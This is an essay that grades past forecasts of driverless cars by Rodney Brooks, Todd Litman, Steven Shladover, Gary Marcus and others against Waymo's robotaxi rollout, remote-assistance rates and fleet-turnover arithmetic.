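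At the start of 2024, this forecast seemed likely to hold after all. Brooks wrote next to it that the event had "looked like it was getting close until the dirty laundry came out," meaning the news about Cruise's remote workers. That week, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that skeptics confounded by the arrival of robotaxis might now feel "ultimately validated," because the authorities had ordered the cars off the streets. But the order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo's San Francisco service opened to everyone that June.

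In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He added that it was not what everyone had expected, because humans were in the loop, and that regular users knew it offered fewer places to stop than a human driver would. He has treated that forecast, dated NET (no earlier than) 2032, as closed ever since. In his mid-2026 review he counted six dated forecasts about cars still to be decided, excluding the "not in my lifetime" ones, and that count is correct only if the NET 2032 forecast is left out.

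Brooks argues against marking the prediction red because, in 2018, everybody understood a self-driving car to mean Level 4, a car that took its passengers wherever they told it to go with no further human input. Level 4 as promised did not include a person in an office telling the car to go around a truck. A service that needs such people looks like Level 4 to an outsider but is somewhat less. Brooks also argues that companies wanted driverless taxis because they would not have to pay drivers, and every remote worker reduces that saving. A service with a large hidden staff might therefore never spread as the promised one would have.

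His critics think he has changed the test. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter called sashank_1509 wrote that the standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. If the company announced that its cars needed help only once in a thousand miles, Brooks could reply that this would still mean billions of interventions across all the miles Americans drive. The essayist Gwern called his criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty," and proposed replacing the yearly review with a rock that has "nothing in AI ever works" written on it. One defender replied that a car operated by humans is not self-driving by any sensible definition. Another pointed out that the NET dates were answers to specific promises by executives, and were bold enough by comparison.

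A year later the argument resumed in another Hacker News thread, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. The commenter bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and noted that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. But strange_quark pointed out that a disengagement is a complete return to manual control, so the figure excludes remote advice. Bhelkey then conceded that a car needing help every 10 or 20 minutes would not deserve to be called Level 4.

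How often Waymo's cars need help therefore matters to both sides, and Brooks's estimates have been high. In January 2025 he wrote that they needed it every one or two miles, and a year later he wrote that it was every few miles. Waymo's California filing for the third quarter of 2026 implies about one remote assistance stop every 200 miles, though the true rate of requests may be higher. The rate alone can't settle the question, because Brooks never said how little help would be acceptable.

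The 2018 post is better evidence of what Brooks meant, and it supports his critics. Neither the forecast nor the comment beside it mentions remote help. Brooks distinguished real driverless cars from pretended ones by who was inside. He enjoyed a joke that customers could recognize a driverless Uber because it had two people in the front seat instead of one. He contrasted such cars with the "actual unoccupied cars" that Waymo had just put on the road in Phoenix.

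Brooks also knew in 2018 that remote operators could help robots. Within days of the post, a reader told him about Starship, a company whose delivery robots called on remote operators in difficult situations such as starting to cross a road. Brooks replied that he had been following the company for a couple of years, but was concerned that elderly customers would still have to carry their packages up the steps. He didn't object to the operators or add a condition about them to his forecasts.

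The three conditions for the Tesla count support the same conclusion. Brooks introduced them in May 2019 as requirements for saying that autonomous taxis were on the road, and Waymo's San Francisco service meets all three. In his favor, he had ruled out remote operation that January, long before this forecast was in trouble, so he did not invent the objection to rescue it. But "operating" a car remotely most naturally means driving it, and Waymo's agents only give advice. SAE, whose scale Brooks appeals to, allows such advice at Level 4. SAE's current definitions date from 2021, so they can't show what a reader would have understood in 2018, but they do undercut the claim that Level 4 excludes remote advice.

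His complaint about stops is partly fair. Brooks took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and found that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. An Uber driver would usually do better. But in 2018 Brooks contrasted arbitrary stops with marked ones used for nothing else, and a car that may stop half a block from the door is much closer to an Uber than to a bus.

Brooks has a stronger defense, which he has made surprisingly little use of here. He said at the outset that his milestones were about sustainable businesses. He put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, but revenue doesn't show whether the service makes money, and a commenter in the 2025 thread noted that Waymo had published no official figures that would. If the service loses money on every ride, the forecast could fairly remain open. Unlike the ban on remote help, that condition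 was in the original post. It would be awkward to apply, though, because people could ride in the taxis for years and still need to see Waymo's accounts to know whether the service had met the milestone.

Under the January 2018 wording, Brooks was wrong, and too pessimistic by about seven and a half years if the service began when San Francisco's waiting list ended. The rest of his record depends on whether remote help is acceptable. If it is, his date for the restricted service was almost perfect, but his date for the unrestricted one was far too late. He expected at least ten years between them, and in San Francisco it took about two. If remote help is not acceptable, neither service exists, and he has not yet been too pessimistic about any kind of taxi.

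The scores differ less than the dates. Events have decided, or very nearly decided, nine of the NET forecasts in the table, if the fifty-city and closed-district dates count as safe. Eight are right on the plain reading. Since Brooks claimed certainty, his Brier score is 1/9, or 0.11. If NET 2032 is still open, he has eight out of eight and a perfect 0. If the grader drops the two lane forecasts and the garage forecast because nobody was trying to build these things, the plain reading leaves five right out of six and a score of 0.17. None of these scores measures how far off he was, so a miss of seven and a half years counts the same as a miss of a week, although the difference would matter considerably to a city deciding whether to prepare for driverless taxis.

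Not all of Brooks's errors in the table were pessimistic. He forecast that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. At least one critic cited this forecast as proof that he was a pessimist whose views on driverless cars could be ignored.

### Closing the books early

In the summer of 2026 Brooks decided to retire the long tables and graded every remaining forecast dated before 2030. For the fifty-city forecast, he now allowed the cars to have remote help because, he said, the world had "changed out from under" him. He reasoned that Waymo would grow from five cities to ten in 2026, as it had promised, but could not then grow fivefold to fifty in 2027.

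Waymo did better than that, with 14 cities by September, so it would now need to grow by a factor of about 3.6 rather than five. If it repeated its 2026 growth in 2027, it would reach about 40 cities, and counting suburbs that are among the 100 biggest cities, such as Chandler, would add a few more. Brooks will very probably turn out to be right, but by less than he thought, and he didn't need to declare the result 18 months ahead.

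The concession on remote help matters more than the early call. In 2018 Brooks defined the fifty-city service as "such" a service "as above," referring to the rows above it, so "driverless" should mean the same thing in all of them. But he now accepts remotely assisted cars for the fifty-city forecast, which holds either way. In the NET 2032 row he still rejects them because they have humans in the loop, and accepting them there would make him wrong and give him a red mark.

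He was harder on himself about his forecast that a city would close an area to human drivers so that driverless cars could coordinate with one another undisturbed. In 2026 he wrote that he had been overly optimistic and that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had given the idea any thought. This was his only driverless-car forecast with a BY date, and it will likely miss that date.

### Will remote help decide who makes money?

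In March 2025, Brooks made a new forecast in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, covering the period up to January 1, 2036. He predicted that Waymo and Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeeded or were abandoned in the United States. "No one else matters," he wrote. He expected the key measure to be how often humans had to intervene, because that would determine profitability.

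This follows from his objection to remote help. A taxi company that replaces its drivers with a large staff of helpers has spent billions of dollars to move its wage bill from the car to an office. He also counts workers other than the agents who answer the cars' questions as helpers. In January 2026 he described an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs that a taxi driver would do, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

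The staffing figures that Waymo has published since then count against his argument. Waymo has one agent on duty for about every 43 cars, so if an agent costs as much per hour as a driver, remote advice costs a little over 2 percent of what drivers would. Halving the rate of intervention would then save about 1 percent of a driver's wage, much less than Waymo could gain by reducing the miles its cars drive empty. A commenter in the 2025 thread had made the general point by comparing the cars to factories, where automation paid off without eliminating the operator, because one operator could run eight machines. A commenter in the 2026 thread guessed that the cost of vehicles and their maintenance would matter more than intervention.

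Intervention could still prove decisive indirectly. Brooks drew attention to the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, when Waymo received more requests for help than its staff could handle. A company that must staff for its worst day needs more people than an average day's figures would suggest, and a city may lose patience with the company before the staffing costs become unacceptable. But Brooks didn't say what rate of intervention would make the business profitable, and the companies don't publish full figures, so whoever grades this part in 2036 will have to rely on judgment.

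Brooks's claim that only Waymo and Zoox matter is easier to check. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. Tesla gave its first rides without a supervisor that same month, but its fleet may still be small, and Brooks could still be right. If Tesla is carrying passengers on Waymo's scale by 2036, he will have been wrong about which companies mattered, regardless of the intervention rate.

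## Todd Litman's yearly planning forecast

Todd Litman founded and directs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, an independent research organization in Canada. He writes for people who decide how wide to make roads and how much parking a city needs. Since 2013 he has repeatedly revised a free report, *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2025), sometimes more than once a year.

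Planners use Litman's forecast. The Transportation Research Board, an American research body, pointed its readers to it in *VTPI* (2020). The American Planning Association lists the April 2022 edition among its resources. French officials attached a translation of the August 2022 edition, *Mise en œuvre des véhicules automatisés* (Litman, 2022), to the papers for a seminar that October.

A first driverless ride matters little to these readers. In *Ready or waiting?*, a magazine article based on the report, Litman explained that cities probably can't narrow their lanes, remove traffic signals or give up much parking until most of the traffic on the affected roads is automated (Litman, 2014). For each decade, he therefore forecasts the driverless share of new cars sold, of all cars in use (the fleet), and of all miles driven. Many of the optimistic forecasts he criticizes were aimed at investors,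 who care mostly about sales.

### Automatic transmissions as a precedent

Litman starts with how long earlier car technologies took to spread. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years, from the 1940s to the 1990s, and added about $1,500 to the price of a car. Airbags took 25 years and navigation systems more than 30. Hybrid engines, which added about $5,000, had only about 4 percent of the market after 25 years. He expects driverless cars to take at least as long because they are more complex and cost more.

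Litman estimated in 2014 that self-driving equipment would add $5,000 to $20,000 to the price of a car even once the technology was mature. With maintenance and subscriptions, the owner would pay an extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year. He put the savings at $500 a year, from 10 percent off $2,000 of fuel and 30 percent off $1,000 of insurance. Most drivers would lose money, so he expected the early buyers to be people with unusual needs, such as wealthy people who can't drive and long-distance commuters.

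Litman then assumes that sales will follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near saturation. He dates the curve by choosing a year when the cars go on sale and assuming that their price premium falls from large to moderate to minimal over the next three decades.

The precedents support slow adoption less firmly than the list suggests, because how long each took depends on the starting date. Litman counts airbags from 1973, but they became standard on some models only in 1988, and a federal mandate made them universal ten years later. In 2020 he added electric cars, with a cycle of more than 100 years. His latest edition still puts them at about 1 percent of sales, far below the actual American share in 2025. Nearly everything on the list is a feature that private owners buy for their own cars, and nothing on it replaces a paid driver.

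Litman at least shows his assumptions, which not all forecasters in this field do. According to TRB's *Realistic Timing Estimates for Automated Vehicle Implementation*, a notice of a study on forecasting methods, most of the literature simply assumes that automated vehicles will become dominant.

### From new cars to all cars

The last step in the method is fleet turnover. Suppose that half of all new cars are driverless from some year on, and that owners replace one car in fifteen each year, oldest first. Each year then adds

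1/2 × 1/15 = 1/30,

or 3.3 percent of all cars. After five years 17 percent of cars are driverless, after ten years 33 percent, and after fifteen years 50 percent. By then the last of the old cars has gone, and the share stops rising unless the share of new sales rises too. Even if every new car were driverless, half the fleet would still take seven and a half years to change over.

Real turnover is probably slower. Litman reports that about half of all cars are more than ten years old, which implies that owners replace one in twenty each year. At that rate, if half of new cars sold were driverless, only 25 percent of the fleet would be driverless after ten years.

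Driverless cars' share of miles driven would grow faster than their share of the fleet, because people drive new cars more. By Litman's figures, a car covers about 15,000 miles in its first year, 10,000 in its tenth and 5,000 in its fifteenth. Cars up to ten years old make up half the fleet but do 80 percent of the driving, so after the same ten years driverless cars would account for 40 percent of miles.

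Litman overlooks this when he argues that a fast transition is implausible. He writes that for most travel to be autonomous by 2045, almost all vehicles made after 2035 would have to be autonomous, and people would have to buy new cars much faster than usual and scrap many that still worked. But his own mileage figures show that faster replacement is unnecessary. If almost all cars sold after 2035 were driverless, they would do roughly 80 percent of the driving by 2045 at the ordinary rate of replacement. The three decades he gives for normal turnover is the time a technology needs to reach 90 percent of the fleet, a much higher threshold than half of all travel. The hard part of his fast scenario is getting almost every buyer to choose a driverless car by 2035.

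### How the dates moved

The earliest forecast below comes from the 2014 article. Litman then used the US highway safety agency's scale, whose top level, Level 4, meant a car that could make a whole trip without a driver. In January 2015 he told an audience that a parent could put a ten-year-old in such a car and it would drive him to Grandma's house, according to Mobility Lab's *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015). In later editions he calls this level of automation Level 5.

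The latest edition has a cover date of May 22, 2025, but Litman cites works from 2026 in it, so he apparently kept editing after that date. Each group of three figures gives the driverless percentage of new sales, the fleet and miles driven.

| | January 2014 | February 2020 | June 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on sale | around 2020 | 2030s | late 2020s or 2030s | late 2020s |
| 2020s | small, no figures | no figures | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
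| 2030s | no figures | 2–5 / 1–2 / 1–4 | same | same |
| 2040s | 50 / 30 / 40 | 20–40 / 10–20 / 10–30 | same | same |
| 2050s | most of the fleet | 40–60 / 20–40 / 30–50 | same | same |
| 2060s | no figures | 80–100 / 40–60 / 50–80 | same | same |
| Half of new sales, as stated in the text | 2040s | 2050s | 2045 | 2045 |

Between 2014 and the February 2020 edition, Litman shifted his whole forecast about a decade later. He moved the start of sales from around 2020 to the 2030s and kept the shape of the curve. His 2014 figures for the 2040s are exactly the midpoints of his 2020 ranges for the 2050s.

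Four months later Litman partly reversed himself. In the abstract of the June 2020 edition he wrote that Level 5 cars might be on sale in some places by the late 2020s, but in his forecasting chapter he still assumed the 2030s. He also moved the date by which half of new cars could be autonomous from the 2050s to 2045, but he didn't change his decade-by-decade table, which gives at most 40 percent for the 2040s. In the latest edition he settles on the late 2020s for the start of sales, but the summary and the table are still inconsistent about 2045. A planner who reads the summary will expect half of new cars to be autonomous perhaps ten years sooner than one who uses the table.

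Litman didn't mention in the June 2020 abstract or forecasting chapter that his dates had been different in February, and he doesn't compare his forecasts with earlier ones in the latest summary or conclusions. Revising a planning forecast is sensible, since a city needs the best current estimate. But readers who want to check Litman's earlier dates have to find old copies on other organizations' websites, whereas Brooks reprints his 2018 dates every January.

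Some of his forecasts also count years from the present, so their dates move later even when the wording stays the same. In June 2020 he wrote that reliable Level 5 operation might be five years away or might take another 25, which meant 2025 to 2045. The latest edition repeats the sentence, which now means 2030 to 2050.

### What has come due

Litman's assumption that fully driverless cars would go on sale around 2020 was too optimistic. In September 2025, PropertyCasualty360's *The latest on autonomous vehicles* reported that the public still could not buy a Level 4 or Level 5 car. Litman had introduced the date "for argument's sake" and warned that sales might not begin until the 2030s or 2040s, so the date was weaker than a prediction. Still, his figures for later decades depended on it, and he had to move them when it proved wrong.

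Litman was more accurate about the cars people would be able to buy. In 2014 he expected autonomous cars in the 2020s to be expensive novelties that worked in limited conditions and needed a licensed driver ready to take over. That fairly describes the private market, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, but not Waymo's taxis.

Litman's zeros for the 2020s are correct so far. A Level 4 model would need about 70,000 to 90,000 American buyers a year to reach even half a percent of new sales, and Waymo's 4,000 taxis are a negligible part of the fleet. Litman quotes a much higher 2017 forecast by the think tank RethinkX, which predicted that on-demand autonomous electric vehicles would provide 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. With just over three years left, his forecast is far closer than RethinkX's.

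Litman has also left in another date that has passed. In June 2020 he wrote that "optimistically" autonomous vehicles would be safe and reliable by 2025, and the conclusion of the latest edition gives the same date for Level 5. No Level 5 car existed by the end of 2025. "Optimistically" makes 2025 the earliest date he considered plausible, so it works like one of Brooks's NET dates, and events have not contradicted it. As a description of the present, though, it has been wrong since the start of 2026.

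His forecasts for taxis are harder to grade. In the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's edition current in August 2018, Litman wrote that self-driving taxis might become available in many urban areas in the 2020s and 2030s. That forecast is doing well, since the taxis were operating in 14 American cities by September 2026. In the latest edition, however, he describes them as "being tested in some jurisdictions" and thinks they probably won't be widely available until the 2030s. He never defines "widely". He was too pessimistic by at least three years if 14 cities are enough, but he may well be right if most Americans must be able to hail one.

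Litman's late 2020s forecast for Level 5 cars runs through the end of 2029, and he may again prove too optimistic because of the reliability problem he described. In February 2020 he estimated that cars could drive themselves in about 90 percent of conditions. At 99 percent, he argued, a typical owner would still fail to reach a destination about ten times a year, and at 99.9 percent about once, with each improvement much harder than the last. Waymo has thousands of cars, but its suspensions for storms and freeway construction show that it still hasn't solved this problem.

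The figures for the 2030s can be checked during that decade, but nobody can grade the main forecasts, half of new sales by 2045 and half of the fleet by 2060, until the 2040s at the earliest. A good result in the 2020s only weakly supports them, because a much steeper curve that started a few years later would also be at zero this decade, as Litman's is.

According to Mobility Lab's headline, driverless cars would be "ready" in 2060, but the article gives 2060 or later as Litman's date for when they would saturate the market and middle-income families could afford them. Judging Litman by the headline would make him seem about 40 years more pessimistic about the first driverless cars than he was.

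### Cars that nobody has to buy

Litman's figures describe driverless cars spreading from one private buyer to the next, but so far the cars have spread through companies that own fleets. The obstacles he identified affect those companies differently. A household weighs the extra cost of a driverless car against savings of $500 a year, while a taxi company weighs it against a driver's wages. If the car won't drive in a storm, a private owner is stranded, but a taxi company can turn down the trip.

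Litman partly foresaw this. In 2014 he noted that better taxi services might arrive while autonomous cars were still rare and expensive. In both 2020 editions he expected commercial vehicles, by which he meant buses and long-haul trucks, to be automated first because of their labor costs. The latest edition adds "local taxi services" to that group, several years after Waymo opened one to the public. He has never included this in his figures, where the stages still depend on the premium a car buyer pays.

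Litman's travel forecast could come true while his sales and fleet forecasts fail, because taxis run all day. In February 2026 each Waymo car averaged about 1,330 miles a week, or 69,000 a year, roughly seven times the 10,000 that Litman gives for a typical motorist. At 10,000 miles each, America's 280 million vehicles drive 2.8 trillion miles a year. For the 2030s, Litman expects driverless cars to account for at least 1 percent of travel, or 28 billion miles. About 400,000 taxis could drive that far at Waymo's rate. Those taxis would be only 0.14 percent of all US vehicles, whereas he expects driverless cars to be 1 to 2 percent by then.

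That would take a hundred times as many cars as Waymo had in May 2026. If the fleet doubled every year, which is far from certain, it would reach that size in early 2033. Many of the miles would also be driven without passengers, as nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were in the third quarter of 2026, so the taxis' share of people's trips would be smaller.

Litman has a good reason to doubt that driverless taxis could expand much further. He calculates that sharing vehicles generally saves money only for people who drive less than about 6,000 miles a year. In an early version of the forecast, reprinted by TrafficInfraTech as *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, he also noted that people like to keep equipment in their cars and carry dirty loads. He estimates that local urban trips make up 20 percent of travel, and local suburban and rural trips 50 percent. Even if driverless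 taxis took every local trip in every city, people would still drive themselves for most of their miles. His broad conclusion that human drivers will dominate American roads for decades could therefore be right even though he had the wrong buyers in mind.

The error matters sooner for city streets. In the latest edition, Litman advises planners to manage parking and passenger loading in the 2040s and 2050s, when he expects driverless cars to be common. But the San Francisco Bay Area already had more than 1,200 Waymo taxis that needed places to stop in September 2026.

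## Dated statements in essays and interviews

Brooks and Litman repeatedly revisited their forecasts, but most other skeptics named a year only once, in an essay or a newspaper column. These one-time predictions are still worth grading, but only from the original wording, because a slight paraphrase can change which event they seem to refer to.

### Shladover's 2075

Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a transportation technology research program at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most distant date of any well-known expert. In *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, he predicted that cars able to drive themselves "in every situation" would "not be here until 2075." He wrote that they could come sooner, "but not by much."

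Shladover used to tell people that Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, but people began quoting him as saying that it would arrive in 2040. His new date was 2075. He described many obstacles, most of them in software, but didn't explain why they led him to 2075 rather than, say, 2055.

Driverless taxis do not contradict this forecast, because they are Level 4 vehicles and Shladover was writing about Level 5. Waymo was still suspending service for storms in November 2026, so its cars were far from Level 5. Taken literally, "every situation" is a stricter standard than Level 5, since a Level 5 car may stop wherever a human driver would have to.

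Shladover's prediction would be wrong if, well before 2075, someone built a car that could drive nearly anywhere a competent person can. "Not by much" leaves the margin vague, but a Level 5 car in 2070 would probably be close enough, while one in 2045 would be 30 years early. In his latest edition, Litman predicts that such cars will go on sale in the late 2020s, about 45 years before Shladover's date. Both prominent skeptics thought the industry was too optimistic, but a city planner can learn very little from that about when to expect these cars.

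Shladover also made several nearer forecasts in the article, most of them for the following ten years. That period ended in June 2026.

| Event | His words on timing or likelihood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with Level 4 automation | "probably within the coming decade" | Right, after little more than four years |
| Garages where cars park themselves | "In all probability, the next 10 years" | Too easy to count for much, since one garage would satisfy it |
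| Slow driverless shuttles on campuses and in pedestrian zones | No separate date | Too easy, for the same reason |
| More automated buses and trucks in lanes of their own | "soon" | Too vague to grade |
| Private cars that drive themselves on certain freeways, as the most widespread form of Level 4 | "probably," within the decade | Wrong |
| No Level 3 cars, except for traffic jams | "conceivable" | Impossible to get wrong |

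Shladover was right that Level 4 was coming soon, but he expected the wrong kind, since his list does not include taxis on ordinary city streets. He joked that on streets full of unpredictable pedestrians, people "should probably just walk or take the subway." He expected freeways to be much easier, at least in fair weather and on stretches mapped in detail.

Almost the opposite happened. Waymo carried the public in taxis on city streets for five years before offering them freeway rides, and it had just halted those rides nationwide when Shladover's ten years ended. As late as September 2025, nobody could buy a Level 4 car for use on freeways or anywhere else.

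His mistake came partly from trusting carmakers' plans. He reported that most major manufacturers were working hard on freeway systems, and that Volvo would test one the next year with 100 cars in Gothenburg, Sweden. He doubted the dates executives announced, but he seems to have assumed that the product they were working on would be the first to arrive.

Dodwell soon quoted the 2075 date in *Driving towards driverless cars*, in the *South China Morning Post*, and similarly predicted that cars able to drive in every situation would not be here "in most of our lifetimes." Unlike Brooks, he did not say how long a lifetime was. He first wrote that he and his reader would probably both be long dead, and later that the reader might still be alive in 2075. Since he took the year from Shladover, the two forecasts are best counted as roughly one.

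### Two dates based on how long cars last

Roger Wentz, who led a trade association for the road safety industry, wrote an opinion piece that appeared in August 2018 as *Why it could take until 2060 to see fully autonomous vehicles* (Billington, 2018). He assumed that autonomous vehicles would become available in 2030. He then added 22 years for the country's cars to turn over twice, and another 11 for the new technology to reach people who buy used cars:

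2030 + 22 + 11 = 2063,

which he rounded to "around 2060." The headline is misleading, because Wentz expected people to *see* autonomous vehicles in 2030. By 2060 he expected them to have replaced every other car.

By Wentz's own figures, the replacement might not be complete. He cited a government survey in which 4 percent of drivers said they would never buy an autonomous vehicle, and calculated that this would leave 10 million or more cars under human control "for some years to come." His forecast for the whole fleet can't be checked for decades. The 2030 starting date can be checked much sooner, but he also wrote that "highly autonomous vehicles may be available by 2020," so it isn't clear how capable the cars of 2030 had to be for the forecast to be right.

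In March 2019, the technology columnist Robert X. Cringely predicted that self-driving cars "won't hit the retail market in any fashion this year" (Cringely, 2019). Musk, by contrast, was predicting that Teslas would have full autonomy by the end of 2019. Cringely was right, but his prediction was fairly safe because only nine months of the year remained.

Cringely thought that the technology was nearly finished and that bad human drivers were the obstacle. He guessed that most cars built from 2020 on would need only a software upgrade to drive themselves. If a few accidents delayed approval, he wrote, driverless cars would seem to arrive overnight in 2030, once enough capable cars were on the road. His reasoning implied that driverless cars needed permission more than further engineering. The 2030 date is still open, but the upgrade had not arrived by September 2025, when no Level 4 car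 was on sale. He was therefore right about 2019 but much too optimistic about the software.

### The MIT brief of 2020

In July 2020, an engineer, a historian of engineering and a doctoral student at MIT published *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, a forecast for policymakers worried about driving jobs. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) wrote that widespread deployment of automated driving without a safety driver on board "will take at least a decade." They expected rural areas and places with cold winters to wait longer, and fully automated driving to be "restricted to limited geographic regions and climates for at least the next decade."

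Both statements amount to "no earlier than July 2030," and both have held so far. They were worth making because RethinkX had forecast that driverless vehicles would dominate American travel by 2030.

The two statements could still get different grades, because "widespread" has no definition. Suppose Waymo's American fleet doubles every year from the 4,000 cars it had in May 2026. By May 2030 it would have

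4,000 × 2⁴ = 64,000 cars,

or about one in 4,400 American vehicles. Driverless cars would still be rare on most roads. They might be common among taxis, though. Leonard and colleagues counted 370,400 jobs for taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs in 2018, and a driverless taxi can work more hours than one person. Someone who cares about those jobs could call the deployment widespread while someone who cares about traffic as a whole would not.

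The statement about regions and climates is easier to prove wrong. If driverless taxis are running through the winter in Denver and many other snowy cities by 2029, it will be mostly wrong. In December 2026 it still described the situation well.

Leonard and colleagues also correctly expected driverless cars to spread gradually, region by region, with large differences in availability across the country. Waymo has expanded this way. They were less clear about speed. When they wrote, Waymo had shown that its cars could drive without anyone at the wheel in Chandler, and they warned that extending this to places without Arizona's sunny, dry climate "may take quite a long time." San Francisco had paid driverless rides at all hours about three years later, and anyone there could hail a Waymo after just under four years. That was slow compared with the industry's promises, but not very long for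 a city trying to plan its bus service.

They also forecast new jobs, including managing vehicles remotely. These jobs now exist, but Waymo has only about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any one time.

Most criticism of driverless cars cannot be checked against a date. Leonard and colleagues cited warnings by two robotics researchers, Missy Cummings of Duke University and Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute, about people failing to pay attention in highly automated cars. Such a warning can be correct and important without indicating when cars will no longer need people to pay attention.

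### From "epic fail" to "common"

In August 2023, shortly after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, published *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*. It began, "I hate to say I told you so." Marcus had warned in a 2016 interview that the cars would struggle with edge cases, the rare situations they were not prepared for. He attached no year to his claims in the essay or in the interview passages he quoted, so neither statement is a forecast that events could contradict. He also wrote that no truly self-driving cars existed yet, because each one had either a safety driver or a person watching remotely.

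Marcus became more specific that November, after Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road and the extent of its remote staffing had become public. He wrote in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* that the industry was "likely to be viewed in a few years as an epic fail." Three years later, that looks wrong. Several companies did fail, including Cruise and the joint venture between Ford and Volkswagen, but driverless taxis run in 14 American cities and the industry carries hundreds of thousands of passengers a week. Marcus could object that he was predicting how people would view the industry, but he gave no way to measure that.

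Another forecast in the same post has held up better. He wrote that the idea of owners sending their cars out to work as self-driving taxis was "not happening this decade, maybe not even next," meaning not before 2030 and possibly not before 2040. This is a good forecast to grade because Tesla had promised exactly this capability, and a single working example before 2030 would refute it. None existed by December 2026, since Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature still required constant supervision in privately owned cars.

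Marcus also predicted that true self-driving was "a LONG way away" if companies were relying heavily on call centers, "eg hourly." Waymo's California filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists remote assistance stops that average about 1,760 a day for a fleet of more than 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, or roughly one per car per day. Unless that count misses most requests for help, Waymo's cars need help much less often than hourly. Marcus's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for Waymo, though it may have been reasonable for Cruise.

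Just over a year later, Marcus took a milder view. In *Review of past predictions*, he included among his 25 predictions for 2025 a "high confidence" one that truly driverless cars would still operate only in "a modest number of cities," mostly Western ones, and "mainly in good weather." He now defined such cars as those in which "no human is required to attend to traffic." By saying that their use would *continue* to be limited, he accepted that they were already in use, whereas in August 2023 he had denied that any existed.

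Most of this forecast was right. At the end of 2025, Waymo was open to the public in five cities, none of them known for snow. His phrase "mainly in the West" is doubtful if he meant the Western world, because Baidu's weekly driverless rides in October 2025 slightly exceeded the roughly 240,000 a week that Waymo gave in California, its largest market, in September. Chinese companies have kept expanding, and by September 2026 Pony.ai alone ran commercial services in Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai, according to Fortune's *Widespread robotaxi adoption could reshape how cities work* (2026).

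At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year had been correct. In nine of the 17, including the one about driverless cars, he predicted that something would "continue," so his score mostly shows that a year is a short time for things to change.

His forecast for 2029 is the most surprising, because half of it is optimistic. According to *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the play-money prediction site Manifold, he expects driverless taxi rides to be "common, but still in limited cities," and available in under half of the world's major cities (those with at least 100,000 people). Marcus apparently made this forecast in 2025, since another item on the list refers to "current (2025)" occupations. His own wording may differ slightly from Manifold's.

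Marcus's prediction that driverless cars will not reach half the world's major cities is almost certain to hold. In 2025, he wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that they had arrived in about ten of the world's 20,000 cities. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 160 in 2029. The world has thousands of cities with more than 100,000 people, so driverless taxis could expand enormously without proving him wrong, whereas a limit of 100 cities would have been a real test of his prediction.

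The forecast could therefore fail only on the word "common," where Marcus may turn out to have been too optimistic. Manifold traders gave the whole forecast a 59 percent chance. That seems low given how safe its second half is, but traders also had to guess how someone would eventually judge "common." The market's creator planned to settle it by "general consensus" and chose not to bet because that standard was so loosely defined.

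It is hard to believe both that people will regard the driverless car industry as an epic failure and that driverless cars will be common six years later. Marcus changed his forecasts a lot in about two years, and he was right to. But quoted alone, the 2023 post would make him look foolish and the 2029 forecast would make him look like a cautious supporter of the technology.

### Validated too soon

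Michael Hiltzik, like Marcus, concluded too much from Cruise's collapse. In his Los Angeles Times column of January 5, 2024, he suggested that skeptics had been "ultimately validated" and wrote that Brooks's predictions had "held up very well."

Hiltzik called Waymo a money pit for Alphabet, but he wrote as if the order against Cruise had applied to every robotaxi. Less than six months later, anyone in San Francisco could hail a Waymo.

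Even if the order had covered Waymo, "ultimately" would have been premature. In early 2024, Brooks's forecast of taxis with arbitrary stops "no earlier than 2032" could still fail at any time in the next eight years. A setback made the forecast more likely to hold but could not confirm it. Only skeptics whose dates had already passed could have been proved right by then, such as those who had said there would be no Tesla robotaxis in 2020.

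Hiltzik also relied heavily on Brooks's grading of his own predictions. He repeated the latest scorecard's statement that "there are no self driving cars deployed," which depends on Brooks's strict view of remote help. A reader who did not share that view or did not know about it would have gotten the wrong idea of what was on San Francisco's streets.

A few months earlier, a well-known enthusiast had made the opposite mistake. Marcus reported that within hours of California's decision in August 2023, the enthusiast all but declared victory, posting that self-driving cars had arrived "slightly late." Cruise stopped driving about eleven weeks later. The post has proved more accurate than the column, but neither writer waited to see whether the service would last.

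### Remarks that people remember

A collection of quotations is a poor sample of what skeptics believed. Editors and readers are more likely to repeat a striking date than a dull one, and forecasters have little reason to bring up their failed forecasts. Suppose twenty columnists each name a different year from 2016 to 2035 for the first public driverless taxi service. Even if all twenty are guessing, the one who names 2020 will look perceptive. To judge that columnist, a reader would need to know the other nineteen guesses or the columnist's other forecasts.

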